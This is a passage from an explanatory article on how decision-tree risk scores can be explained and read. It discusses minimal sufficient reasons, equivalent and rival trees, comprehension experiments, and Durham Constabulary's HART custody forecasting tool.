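minimal sufficient reasons, although no path has more than $\log_2(n+1)$ questions. With 63 factors, that means six questions per path and at least 431,439 reasons per person. Most of them must use facts that are not on the person's path, because six conditions can't supply more than 20 minimal reasons between them.

In one extreme case found in practice, a tree that classified images of handwritten digits had 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient reasons for its classification of a single image, some of which had very little in common. A reader shown only one of them would learn almost nothing about the others.

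Their remedy is to summarise the reasons. A feature is necessary if it appears in every minimal sufficient reason and relevant if it appears in at least one, and software can find both kinds quickly without listing the reasons. At the cut-off of 0.35, the 45-year-old's missed appointments are necessary, while age and the recent move are relevant but not necessary. A letter could explain that the missed appointments were part of every reason for the flag, and that combining them with either the claimant's age or the recent move was enough to trigger it. This is hardly longer than giving either reason alone, and the office no longer chooses whether to mention age.

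### Is the path still what the model did?

One argument for showing the full path is that the software did check the 45-year-old's missed appointments. A letter that leaves them out describes the rule but doesn't show every record the office used. A claimant who sees "2 or more missed appointments" can object that they attended one of them. The correction wouldn't change the current result, but it could prevent a flag later.

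But the procedure is partly accidental. At a cut-off of 0.50, the tree below flags exactly the same people as the example tree, and it has the same number of questions and leaves.

```
At this address under 365 days?
├─ yes → Age under 30?
│         ├─ yes → flagged
│         └─ no  → not flagged
└─ no  → Age under 30?
          ├─ yes → not flagged
          └─ no  → Fewer than 2 missed appointments?
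                    ├─ yes → not flagged
                    └─ no  → flagged
```

In this version, the 45-year-old's path has only two conditions, and neither is about missed appointments. But claimants aged 30 or over with a settled address and no missed appointments now have "at least 365 days at this address" on their path, which makes no difference to their result and isn't on their path in the original tree.

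McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, measured how often different trees express the same rule. They listed every tree with up to three levels of questions that came close to the best possible performance on the COMPAS data, and found 12,785 on average across five samples of the data. When they reduced each tree to its yes-or-no rule, only 2,135 different rules remained. An average of about six trees therefore expressed each rule, so a developer who had settled on a rule could still have shown people several different sets of paths.

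They also show that the order of the questions is a poor guide to importance. In a simulation, the correct answer was "yes" only when two equally important factors were both present. Two trees, each starting with a different factor, represented this rule perfectly. A standard measure of importance gave one factor twice the score of the other, and the higher-scoring factor differed between the trees. Readers who assume that the question at the top of a diagram mattered most could also mistake equally important factors for unequal ones.

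Following the path can also delay a decision unnecessarily. If the office had lost the 45-year-old's attendance record, software following the original tree would stop at the question about missed appointments, even though neither answer could lead to a flag. McTavish and colleagues deleted half of the values at random from several datasets and counted how many cases a tree could still decide. On the COMPAS data, checking whether the remaining facts were enough to determine the result decided 2.4 times as many cases as following the path.

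Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) criticise the method behind these results in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*. The method reduces each tree to the shortest possible formula, which can take exponentially long, and it may treat two equivalent trees as different if the software doesn't run in exactly the same way each time. They offer algorithms that avoid both problems. If the COMPAS count included equivalent trees wrongly treated as different, the true number of different rules would be below 2,135, which would make the choice of path look even more arbitrary.

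The reply is therefore right about exact scores and about which records the office used, but it doesn't show that every condition on the path is a reason for the result. A decision letter could give the minimal sufficient reason and the cut-off it depends on, and the office could supply the full path to anyone who wants to check the data.

### Rival trees that predict almost as well

The redrawn tree flags the same people as the original. Other trees flag different people and still predict almost as well. Researchers call the collection of all near-best models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it for trees by giving each tree *T* a cost:

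$$C(T) = \text{share of cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

The set contains every tree, up to a chosen depth, whose penalized error is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times that of the best tree. With λ, the penalty per leaf, at 0.01, an extra leaf lowers the penalized error only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. With ε at 0.05, the set includes trees whose penalized error is up to 5 percent higher than the best tree's.

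The main example in *TimberTrek*, a program for exploring such sets, uses these settings. It contains 1,365 trees generated from the COMPAS data, with 5,384 decision paths between them. The program draws the trees as concentric rings. The innermost ring shows the first question and the next ring the second, and segments that lead to more trees are larger. Clicking on a segment narrows the display to the trees that start that way.

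Every tree asks about prior crimes, and more than half start with such a question. But 33 of the trees use neither age nor sex. A court or agency that used one of the others could give a defendant a correct path containing "under 26" or "male", but the path wouldn't show that similarly accurate trees use neither. Predictive accuracy alone would therefore be a weak defence for including age or sex. Leaving them out wouldn't necessarily make a tree fair, however, because prior crimes may vary with both.

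The designers describe an imaginary data scientist searching for these 33 trees, so the scenario doesn't show that real users would find them or choose well among them. A single rule drawn in six ways can count as six trees, so the "more than half" that start with prior crimes may include many repeats. Repeats don't affect the finding that some trees need neither age nor sex, since one such tree is enough to establish it.

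Two trees can be about equally accurate overall and still give a small group very different scores. Splitting the example tree's 200 past cases of people under 30 at two missed appointments, rather than at 365 days, gave fraud rates of 50 and 40 percent instead of 60 and 30. A rival tree could use the missed-appointments split for people under 30 and otherwise be the same. If the 50 percent rate belonged to those who had missed two or more, the rival tree would give the example claimant, who missed three, a score of 0.50 instead of 0.30, and the office would flag them.

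The example tree gives the right result in 130 of these 200 cases, and the rival in 110. If people under 30 made up a tenth of all past cases, the rival would be only one percentage point less accurate overall. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy might regard the two trees as interchangeable, even though they disagree about the example claimant and their accuracy for people under 30 differs by ten percentage points.

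Arslan and colleagues note that with only ten factors and four levels of questions, the set of rival trees may contain more than a trillion. Their program lists the best trees first, so a developer can stop after, say, the first thousand and look through those for fairer or simpler ones.

Until recently, developers of programs like this had to choose the possible split thresholds in advance, often just a few for each factor. If the choices for days at an address were 300 and 500, for instance, the program would never find the example tree. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that can consider every possible threshold. When the researchers started with no thresholds and gradually added them, the number of near-best trees kept growing, and for some datasets new factors appeared late in the search. The number of people who got conflicting predictions from different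 trees took longer to settle than the list of important factors did. An agency that checked for rival trees using only a few round-number thresholds could therefore miss many of the people whose result depends on which tree it picked.

A full search for alternative trees is now possible for some real datasets. On a standard set of census records with 27,237 possible split thresholds, an exact search took about 39 hours and an approximate one took about five minutes. Across 20 datasets, the better approximate versions found nearly all the trees found by the most complete search available. An agency could run such a search before choosing a tree, and record which alternatives it rejected and why.

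### A path is not a cause

*TimberTrek* describes each near-best tree as a different and incomplete explanation of the real world. Even "explanation" may be too strong, because a tree only shows which questions separated the past cases. Recent movers under 30 had a higher fraud rate in the example data, but moving house may not have made any of them dishonest. The tree would be the same if they had more trouble keeping their paperwork up to date, or if investigators looked harder at people with new addresses.

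Finding the minimal sufficient reason doesn't solve this problem, because it identifies only the facts that guarantee a result within one tree. Another tree that predicts about as well may guarantee the same result with different facts. If one tree uses the address and another uses missed appointments, and both predict equally well, their accuracy gives no reason to treat either fact as a cause of fraud. A caseworker who thought the path showed the causes of fraud might advise a young claimant to stay at the same address for a year, which would halve the score without making the claimant any less likely to commit fraud.

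## Experiments on how well people read decision trees

Caseworkers have to read a decision path correctly before they can judge how much they can learn from it. Researchers have studied how well students, computing specialists and online volunteers understand decision trees, mostly using trees not much bigger than the example tree. Some studies measured whether people could answer questions about a tree, and others asked whether people felt they understood it. The same reader can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

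Studies often measure understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do with a new case. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment that counted how many of 20 AI decisions each participant could predict from the explanations, and separately collected participants' own ratings. The researchers treat correct prediction as a minimum requirement. An explanation that doesn't help people predict the AI in a simple test is unlikely to improve their decisions at work, but passing the test doesn't guarantee better decisions.

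### Finding the right leaf is the easy part

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports an online survey with 98 questions. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered everything and 17 did only the easiest task. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish, so respondents needed only elementary biology.

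Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers. The table gives an equivalent question about the example tree for each.

| Task | Equivalent question about the example tree | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | What does a claimant aged 29, with 400 days at the address and 3 missed appointments, score? | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Explain | For this claimant to score 0.60 instead, which facts must change, which must stay the same and which don't matter? | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
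| Validate | Does the tree agree that people who score 0.55 have missed fewer than 2 appointments? | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Discover | If most flagged claimants are young people who have just moved, what is different about the others? | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

A reader can classify a case by following one route down the tree, but to explain how the result could change, they have to find another leaf and compare two routes. In the example, the address must change, the age must stay under 30 and the missed appointments don't matter. The explain task also needed more clicks than the others, which accounts for part of the extra time.

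Readers don't have to classify a case themselves when the drawing highlights its path, so the 97.6 percent figure for classifying is the least useful of the four for judging a decision letter. A claimant who wants to know what would change the score is doing the explain task, in which about one answer in eight was wrong. An auditor who notices that the example tree flags some older people for being settled is doing something closer to the discover task, in which more than a quarter of answers were wrong.

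These respondents also knew far more about computing than most claimants or caseworkers do. They were researchers in data mining and artificial intelligence, other computing specialists, and students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course. Experts got 96 percent of the explain questions and 89 percent of the discover questions right, compared with 83 and 64 percent for students. The two groups did equally well at validating statements, so experience seems to matter most when a reader has to compare different parts of the tree.

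The conditions also favoured good results. Respondents had to answer a practice question correctly before each task, whereas claimants get no practice before they receive a real tree. After answering, respondents saw how they compared with the best, average and worst performers, and interviews showed that this turned the survey into a competition.

### Depth, size and labels

Readers' speed depended more on how far down the tree they had to go than on the tree's size or shape. Piltaver and colleagues call this distance the question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question. In the classify task, greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents rated the deeper questions as harder in 16 of 18. Depth had no effect on accuracy in that task. In the other three tasks, accuracy fell with depth, but the drop was not statistically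 significant.

The number of leaves mattered less, especially when the answer was near the top. The example claimant's path has two questions, so if the office added 50 leaves to the side for people aged 30 or over, the claimant's own result would be almost as easy to follow as before, but it would be much harder to find out what will happen when the claimant turns 30.

When respondents rated whole trees, however, their ratings across 11 trees correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with the depth of the tree (0.57). A large diagram can therefore look difficult even to someone whose own path is short, which is another reason to open only the active branches at first.

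The researchers suggest putting the most important information and the most common cases near the top of a tree. A training algorithm isn't designed to do this, because it selects questions that separate the past outcomes. But a developer can sometimes rearrange the questions without changing anyone's result, as in the redrawn example tree, and could choose the arrangement that gives most people a short path.

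Negative wording made the validate task slower and less accurate, and it had a larger effect than depth, number of leaves or number of branches at each question. This gives some support to Milborrow's suggestion to label both branches with their conditions, so that nobody has to answer "no" to "Fewer than 2 missed appointments?". The support is indirect because the negatives were in the statements respondents checked, not on the branches.

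Respondents also compared pairs of displays on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much easier to understand.

| Preferred display | Alternative | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| coloured diagram | whole tree in plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| meaningful names | meaningless names | 1.54 |
| coloured diagram | plainer diagram | 1.10 |
| shallow branches on the left | branches in random order | 0.56 |

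Adding pie charts to the boxes also helped, but less than meaningful names did. An office with limited time should replace column headings such as `days_at_` with meaningful names before adding charts.

These figures reflect opinions, and each comes from a single comparison. The respondents had also used the coloured diagrams in the earlier tasks, which the researchers acknowledge may have biased them. The plain text version showed the whole tree, so its low rating does not count against a one-sentence explanation such as "under 30 and at least 365 days at this address", which a claimant can read without searching through branches.

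### Trees against tables and written rules

An office could also print the same tree as a table. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, trees with two branches at each question, and two types of written rule. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats. In a vote afterwards, participants clearly preferred tables for ease of use.

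According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were all business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. In the successful tables, each case matched exactly one row, as in the five-row table for the example tree.

Business students are closer to caseworkers than data-mining researchers are, and these results include measures of how well they performed. But the test of equivalence may have given tables an advantage that matters less in a benefits office, because a claimant with one letter doesn't need to compare models as a developer might. Two trees can express the same rule but ask their questions in a different order, and a table of all the combinations makes the match easier to see.

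Other comparisons have had different results. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment with investment strategies in which trees worked better than hierarchical tables, and another in which structured "if, then, else" text worked better than both trees and tables when people had to identify specific conditions. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness* reports a test of DEX, a decision-support program that could show its knowledge as tables of rules, trees, three-dimensional graphs or weights. People's ratings clearly favoured trees. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which introduces a tool for displaying rules, notes that researchers have not agreed that trees are the best format.

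The disagreement makes sense if each format suits different questions, such as whether a score is correct or where a different answer would have led. In that case, an average across all the questions would not help an office choose a format.

Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, tested different ways of laying out written rules and found that some design choices strongly affected reading speed but hardly affected accuracy. The few seconds saved by a good layout may matter little to a claimant with one letter, but they could determine whether a caseworker with 200 files reads the explanations at all.

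### Trees in front of people without technical training

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people in the Vancouver area for *EUCA*. The participants had no technical knowledge of AI, were aged 19 to 73 and worked in fields such as construction, sales, law and cooking. The researchers gave them cards showing different types of explanation and asked which would help in four situations: pricing a house, checking their risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car and preparing for an exam on birds.

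The decision tree on the cards had two factors and two levels, so it was smaller than the example tree. Several people still found it confusing or complicated. One said it was "more like a program in process" and suggested hiding it behind an icon. One person pricing a house said it would be harder to explain to their family, and another said they wouldn't use it for that at all.

Others found the tree useful for comparing results. They looked for their own house on it, then checked neighbouring branches to see what might raise the price. This supports highlighting the reader's path while leaving the other paths visible.

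The most direct complaints about confusion came from the bird task, where people had to relate the branches to pictures of beaks and bellies. A tree about ages and dates might have been easier. The researchers asked for opinions and did not test comprehension, so whether people liked the tree may not show whether they read it correctly.

The interviews revealed misunderstandings of formats that seemed easier. Participants thought written rules resembled human explanations, but some mistook them for instructions that people had given to the AI. A claimant could make the same mistake with a rule about people under 30 who have recently moved, and complain that the council had decided to target them. The claimant could be right to complain about the rule's effect but would be wrong about its origin. A letter could avoid this by explaining that software had derived the rule from past investigations.

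Bar charts of feature contributions were even more popular. Jin and colleagues report that everyone understood them intuitively, and participants chose them 143 of the 248 times they could. But some participants assumed that the bars showed causes, or that each factor worked independently of the others. One planned to concentrate on diet instead of exercise because body weight had the longer bar.

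The researchers also dropped a table version of the rules after the first five interviews because people found it hard to interpret. Five interviews are weak evidence against the experiment with business students, but they suggest that people who have to use tables in a test may find them easier than people who receive one in a letter.

Shorter rules should help any of these readers. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which 600 online workers interpreted sets of rules. Nearly every added complication slowed the workers down, but more rules or new concepts slowed them much more than repeated use of the same factors. This suggests that the second question about the address in the example tree takes readers less effort than a question about a fourth fact would. They may still miss that the address has the opposite effect the second time.

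### Confidence stays level while errors rise

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, tested understanding and opinions in the same experiment. They recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49. Each participant read about patients whom a decision tree had classified as being at high or low risk of coronary heart disease.

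The trees had 6 to 10 leaves, but participants saw the rules only as text. Some explanations gave only the rule that applied to the patient, while others listed every rule that led to a high-risk result and stated which one applied. Participants marked the facts they thought the AI used, first from the patient's details alone and again after reading the explanation. The researchers counted how many of the second set of choices were wrong. They also asked participants whether they now understood how the model would treat another patient, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

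| Explanation | Rated understanding of other cases | Facts misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| one patient's rule, smaller tree | 0.71 | 7% |
| one patient's rule, larger tree | 0.67 | 13% |
| all high-risk rules, smaller tree | 0.72 | 19% |
| all high-risk rules, larger tree | 0.74 | 30% |

The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, but the increase in errors from smaller to larger trees was, for both types of explanation. People made the most errors with the highest-rated explanation.

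The ratings for a single patient's rule are also surprising. The rule doesn't cover patients who don't meet its conditions, so readers should have felt much less able to predict other cases from it than from the full list. A claimant who has seen one path could likewise feel familiar with the whole tree, but in the example tree, turning 30 would move the claimant to a path they hadn't seen.

Readers of one patient's rule had to identify only the facts on that patient's path, while readers of the full list had to identify every fact in the tree. The higher error rate for the full list therefore doesn't prove that the longer explanation left readers knowing less.

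Some answers that counted as errors may have been sensible. The harder explanations used "even if" for facts that seemed to point the other way, and about half the participants or more left those facts out. The researchers illustrate this style with an invented patient, Mr Bender, whose risk is high because he has an unhealthy body-mass index and drinks more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, "even if" he isn't a heavy smoker and doesn't have high cholesterol. The tree in this example would also classify him as high-risk if he smoked heavily or had high cholesterol, so both "even if" conditions are redundant. A reader who ignored them would have found the minimal sufficient reason, but would be marked wrong under the study's measure because the conditions are on the path.

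This could explain some of the errors with one patient's rule, but it explains less about the errors with the full list, where smoking and cholesterol did affect other patients' results. Participants also confused the different cholesterol measurements, a vocabulary problem that a clearer drawing wouldn't solve. Benefits records also contain terms that are easy to confuse, such as "date of registration" and "date of moving in".

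The researchers sorted participants into three groups by their ratings and answers: 11 preferred one patient's rule, 22 mildly favoured the full list, and 16 strongly preferred the full list but criticised its wording. A letter with the person's own rule first and the full list on the next page would probably suit more people than either alone, but it would not make the list easier to understand.

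### The explanations people prefer

A path shows which conditions applied, but not why the result differs from what readers expected. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, tested explanations that deal with such surprises. They used answers from 83 people, 38 of whom had medium or high expertise in machine learning. About half pretended to run a childcare centre that used AI to predict whether it would accept a child. The others pretended to work for a telecommunications company that wanted to predict which customers would leave.

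The trees had 47 and 41 boxes, considerably more than most trees in these experiments, but participants saw only short texts. One text followed the path, and the other added a comparison with what a reader might have expected. For example, children who already had good childcare usually went on a waiting list, but those in average health whose parents had challenging jobs were almost certain to get priority acceptance.

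Participants preferred the text with the comparison in 112 of 205 choices about childcare and the plain path in 45. In the rest, they liked both equally or neither. For the telecommunications company, they preferred the comparison in 117 of 252 choices and the plain path in 78. The difference was greatest when the tree's prediction was not what people had expected. In those childcare cases, they rated how well each text helped them understand the AI's reasoning, giving the comparison 3.61 out of 5 and the plain path 2.66.

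The comparisons averaged 60 words and the plain paths 29, so people may have preferred the comparisons partly for their extra detail. Length can't be the whole explanation, because people did not clearly prefer some types of long text to the short version. The researchers also chose cases with the strongest conflicts, which made the comparisons look more useful than they would for an ordinary result.

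For the example claimant, who scores 0.55 at age 30, a text of this kind could read: "A settled address lowers the score for people under 30. For people aged 30 or over who have missed 2 or more appointments, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.55." Unlike the path alone, this text shows that the settled address raised the claimant's score.

Maruf and colleagues measured opinions, however, and did not test whether the comparisons improved anyone's understanding of the tree. The more strongly people felt that an explanation helped them understand, the more willing they were to act on the prediction, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.64. The telecommunications tree was wrong in about one test case in five, so an explanation that makes people more willing to act could also lead them to act on wrong predictions.

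Another experiment asked 89 people, nearly all in North America, to imagine being patients with a high or low risk of heart disease. After reading the plain path, they chose at least three follow-up questions. When they wanted to understand or change the result, their top choice was which changes would produce a different result. When they wanted to keep a low-risk result, they most often asked which changes would leave it the same. People therefore wanted a counterfactual explanation even when they weren't asked to change anything.

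The answers left out changes of age and gender for brevity and because people usually can't change either in the short term. Leaving them out is reasonable for most medical advice but wouldn't work for the example claimant, whose score will rise to 0.55 at their next birthday. An answer about what would keep the result the same could do more harm, because the claimant would correctly learn from it that missed appointments make no difference if nothing else changes.

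### From volunteers to a benefits office

Recent studies have added little evidence about the people who use or receive real scores. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four written versions of rules for loans and online fraud. With every version, participants correctly identified the effect of a stated condition in 92 to 100 percent of answers, but their preferences varied with their jobs. Finance and risk staff chose a rule that gave the direction of each effect in 57 percent of assessments, while AI researchers chose a points system in 72 percent. An agency that asks its data scientists to choose the clearest format could easily end up with the wrong one for its caseworkers.

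These were not decision trees, and the question was easy enough for almost everybody. In 2025, *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* did test a display of many trees, but on only two people, both regular users of machine-learning tools. The 46 students whom Bastani and colleagues tested also had a background in machine learning.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test how well caseworkers or benefit claimants read the trees behind real scores. One could exist in the social-work or public-administration literature, where researchers might not call it a study of explainable AI. The older experiments described here didn't test this either.

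Data-mining students got more than a third of the discover questions wrong on trees with at most 11 leaves, so an agency has little reason to expect claimants to spot an odd rule in a larger tree. The findings about wording and depth probably also hold outside the experiments, since they come from comparing the same people on different questions. The percentages themselves are probably optimistic for people with less training and less familiar questions.

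Higher stakes could make people read decision trees better or worse than they did in the experiments. A claimant facing an investigation has a stronger reason to read carefully than someone earning £6 for an online survey, and knows their own address history. But the claimant may also be frightened, ill or unable to read Dutch well. Caseworkers know the vocabulary but have other cases to handle, which may limit the time they spend on each tree.

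Some differences between these experiments and real risk scores would remain even with better volunteers. Piltaver's respondents took 17.8 seconds per tree and were 97.6 percent accurate. At that rate, following Rotterdam's 500 trees for one person's score would take almost two and a half hours, and the reader would reach the wrong leaf in about 12 of them. The reader would still have to add up 500 leaf values. Rotterdam's trees could also be deeper and had more obscure factor names, so real readers would be slower and less accurate.

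Even the example tree requires readers to compare a score with a separate cut-off, which these tests did not ask them to do. The leaves in the animal and heart-disease trees held a result, such as "bird" or "high risk". A leaf in the example tree holds a score, so someone could follow the path to 0.30 correctly without knowing whether 0.30 is high.

The experiments on trees also did not ask people to catch a wrong record. Respondents could have answered every question correctly without noticing that a clerk had typed 40 days instead of 400. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the people who were best at predicting the model's output were not the best at correcting its mistakes. A high score on a reading test is therefore weak evidence that a caseworker will notice a bad flag.

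A more useful experiment would give caseworkers realistic files with a few planted errors, and randomly show them the score alone, the score with a path, or the score with a prompt to check the address date. It would measure how many errors they caught and how many correct flags they cancelled. Claimants could receive a letter and answer a question such as "What will happen to this score when the person turns 30?"

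Recruiting suitable participants would be difficult but possible. For *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare professionals and 51 patients with diabetes to judge explanations of a risk score. The score came from a logistic regression, so the results don't show how well either group would read a tree. But before this study, a smaller group of healthcare workers told the researchers that a display of feature contributions was too complex and detailed, and the researchers simplified it.

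## Durham's custody officers and child-welfare call screeners: explanations in frontline use

Those experiments lacked readers like the custody officers in Durham, in north-east England, and the child-welfare screeners in Colorado. Both groups took part in research on a risk score designed for their own work. The officers in the study could not see the Durham score, which came from a random forest. The Colorado screeners saw detailed explanations of their score, but its model contained no trees.

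### 509 votes on one arrest

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast whether a newly arrested person would offend in the next two years. The force developed it with the Cambridge criminologist Geoffrey Barnes, using about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. The most detailed account is *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), a master's thesis by the force's head of criminal justice, supervised by Barnes. "High risk" meant a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery, wounding, or a sexual or firearms offence. "Moderate risk" meant any other new offence, and "low risk" meant none.

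HART mainly helped Durham's custody officers decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution and a criminal record if they kept to a four-month contract. Early press reports described a broader use, deciding whom to keep in custody. According to Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, only people with a moderate forecast were eligible for Checkpoint, so a forecast of either low or high risk ruled a person out.

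HART used 34 facts about each person. UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* reports that 29 of them concerned previous offending, and that the others included age, gender and the first part of the postcode. The software built each of the 509 trees from a random selection of past events and a random selection of factors, so no two trees were the same. Each tree placed the person in one of the three classes, and the class with the most votes became the forecast:

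$$\text{forecast}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \sum_{b=1}^{509}\mathbb{1}\left[T_b(x)=k\right]$$

Here $T_b(x)$ is the class tree *b* assigns to record *x*, and the sum counts the votes for class *k*. Every vote counts the same, unlike the leaf values in Rotterdam's model, and a class can win without a majority.

Urwin ran 14,882 custody events from 2013 through the finished model and compared the forecasts with what the police recorded over the following two years. The thesis gives the votes for nine people, including these four.

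| Case | High | Moderate | Low | Forecast | Next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 37 | 454 | low | arrest for rape, no further action |
| 2 | 115 | 196 | 198 | low | charges of arson and grievous bodily harm, acquittal |
| 6 | 248 | 242 | 19 | high | no arrest |
| 9 | 414 | 87 | 8 | high | a serious offence |

In case 2, 311 of the 509 trees predicted a new offence, but their predictions differed on how serious it would be, so "low" won by two votes. If two of the "low" votes had been "moderate", the person would have been eligible for Checkpoint. An officer who saw only the word "low" would not have known that the forecast was so close, or that most of the trees had predicted a new offence.

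Urwin counts cases 1 and 2 as the worst kind of error, a low forecast followed by a serious offence. But the last column shows that neither led to a conviction, and neither did the only other example of this error in the thesis. Yeung and Harkens object that HART was trained on arrests, which are a poor guide to who has committed a crime, and that its developers should have called it an arrest predictor. If the people in cases 1 and 2 were innocent of the later allegations, the forecasts may not have been wrong.

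### How the force's view of errors changed the forecasts

A serious offence followed only about 11 percent of the custody events used to build HART. A model that treats all mistakes alike can get most cases right while missing many of the rare serious ones. Urwin calls a forecast that is too low a "dangerous error" and one that is too high a "cautious error". Durham's police force accepted more cautious errors to have fewer dangerous ones, and Barnes built this preference into the forest.

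A common way to do this is to give extra weight in training to the cases that are worse to get wrong. Suppose a tree in a voting forest had the same questions as the example tree, and each leaf voted for the more common outcome among its past cases. The example claimant's leaf holds 100 past cases, 30 of them fraud, so it would vote "no fraud". If the office decided that missing a fraud was three times as bad as a false alarm, the software could count every fraud case three times. The leaf would then have 90 counts of fraud against 70 of no fraud and would vote "fraud".

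With a weight of *w*, a leaf votes "fraud" when its real share of fraud cases is above

$$\frac{1}{1+w},$$

which is 0.25 when *w* is 3. Tripling the weight therefore has the same effect on this tree as lowering the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.25. The difference is that an office can point to a cut-off and change it in an afternoon. A weight used in training is already part of every vote, so a caseworker who reads the paths or counts the votes has no way to see it. In a real forest, the weights can also change which questions the software chooses.

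The table shows what happened after each type of forecast in the 2013 test, calculated from Urwin's figures.

| Forecast | Share of custody events | Serious offence | Other offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.5% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 51.0% | 9.6% | 63.8% | 26.6% |
| Low | 30.6% | 2.4% | 19.0% | 78.6% |

HART classed 18.5 percent of the events as high risk, but a serious offence followed only 11.9 percent of all events. About two in three high-risk forecasts were too high. Overall, 62.8 percent of forecasts were right, and HART made 2.26 cautious errors for every dangerous one.

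News coverage made the model sound much more accurate. The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that low forecasts were accurate 98 percent of the time and high forecasts 88 percent. These figures seem to come from the table. About 98 percent of low forecasts were not followed by a serious offence, though a fifth were followed by some offence. About 88 percent of high forecasts were followed by an offence, though usually not a serious one. Both figures count a forecast as wrong only if it confused high with low. About one in three people with a high forecast committed a serious offence, but an officer who took "88 percent accurate" at face value would think that such a person was very likely to commit one.

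Urwin's reassurance that Durham could be 98 percent sure the worst case would not happen also covers less than it seems to. Of the roughly 1,765 custody events that led to a recorded serious offence, HART had forecast 931 as high risk, only 108 as low and about 726 as moderate, the class eligible for Checkpoint.

If HART had been deciding eligibility in 2013, its cautious errors would have given a high forecast to about 1,490 events with a truly moderate outcome, and the people involved would have lost the chance to avoid prosecution. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, argue that people choosing such a tool need to know about these trade-offs, because the acceptable balance depends on what the forecast is for. More false alarms may be tolerable when a high score brings extra help than when it leads to detention.

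### What officers saw on the screen

At first, officers recorded on screen whether they thought the suspect would be arrested for a new offence in the Durham force area within two years, and whether any such offence would be serious. Their answers amounted to a forecast of high, moderate or low risk. HART made its own forecast in the background, but the force hid it from officers so that it could not influence them, an approach Urwin calls "wilful blindness".

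Officers still couldn't see the forecasts when Urwin finished the thesis in December 2016. Urwin expected them to be shown one of the three risk groups eventually, and wondered whether they would use the forecast only when it confirmed what they already thought. The following May, Robotics Law Journal (2017) described a coming trial in which officers would have access to HART in a random selection of cases. It also said that an audit trail of how HART reached its decisions should be available for inspection.

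A trial like that could have shown whether seeing the forecast changed officers' decisions, but the published comparison of HART with its officers measured accuracy instead. It is also unclear whether officers ever saw the vote counts, let alone a decision path. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a study of tools used in UK criminal justice, found that information about them was hard to obtain and often too limited to evaluate them satisfactorily.

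### Would publishing every tree have let an officer check a forecast?

HART contained more than 4.2 million decision points. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, say the details could be made freely available to the public but would take a huge amount of time and effort to understand. They also see vast potential for misunderstanding and even deliberate misrepresentation. Two of the four authors, Urwin and Barnes, were writing about a model they had helped develop.

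Durham's model has 4.2 million decision points across 509 trees, or about 8,250 per tree. If a tree of that size branches evenly, each path has about 13 questions, so one suspect's 509 paths would contain about 6,600 answers. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Barnes presents this complexity as a strength, since no human could hold so many combinations in mind. For the same reason, nobody can check a forecast by reading the paths behind it.

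Software could run the published trees, though. An officer who noticed a mistake in the suspect's age at first offence could then correct it and recount the votes. In case 2, a correction that changed two votes could have changed the forecast. A defence lawyer could do the same, and researchers could change one fact for thousands of people, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. The fear that people will misunderstand the trees is therefore a stronger reason to publish them with a tool for running them than to keep them private.

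Another objection to disclosure is that people might conceal or manipulate whatever triggers a high score. Kent and colleagues think this may give police forces legitimate reasons for secrecy. The argument is fairly weak for HART, because a suspect can do little to change or hide 29 facts about past offences. Kent and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, HART's source code is not publicly available.

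Even full access to the trees would not have given an officer the information that HART lacked. The model used only Durham's own records, so it had no data on arrests elsewhere in the country. For five of Urwin's nine cases, the Police National Computer held warning markers, for example about violence or mental health, that HART couldn't use. Case 1 had such a marker, a fuller criminal history on the national computer, and intelligence in another national database. An officer could have checked all 454 paths that voted "low" and found every answer correct, but none of those paths included the national records that might have changed the officer's mind.

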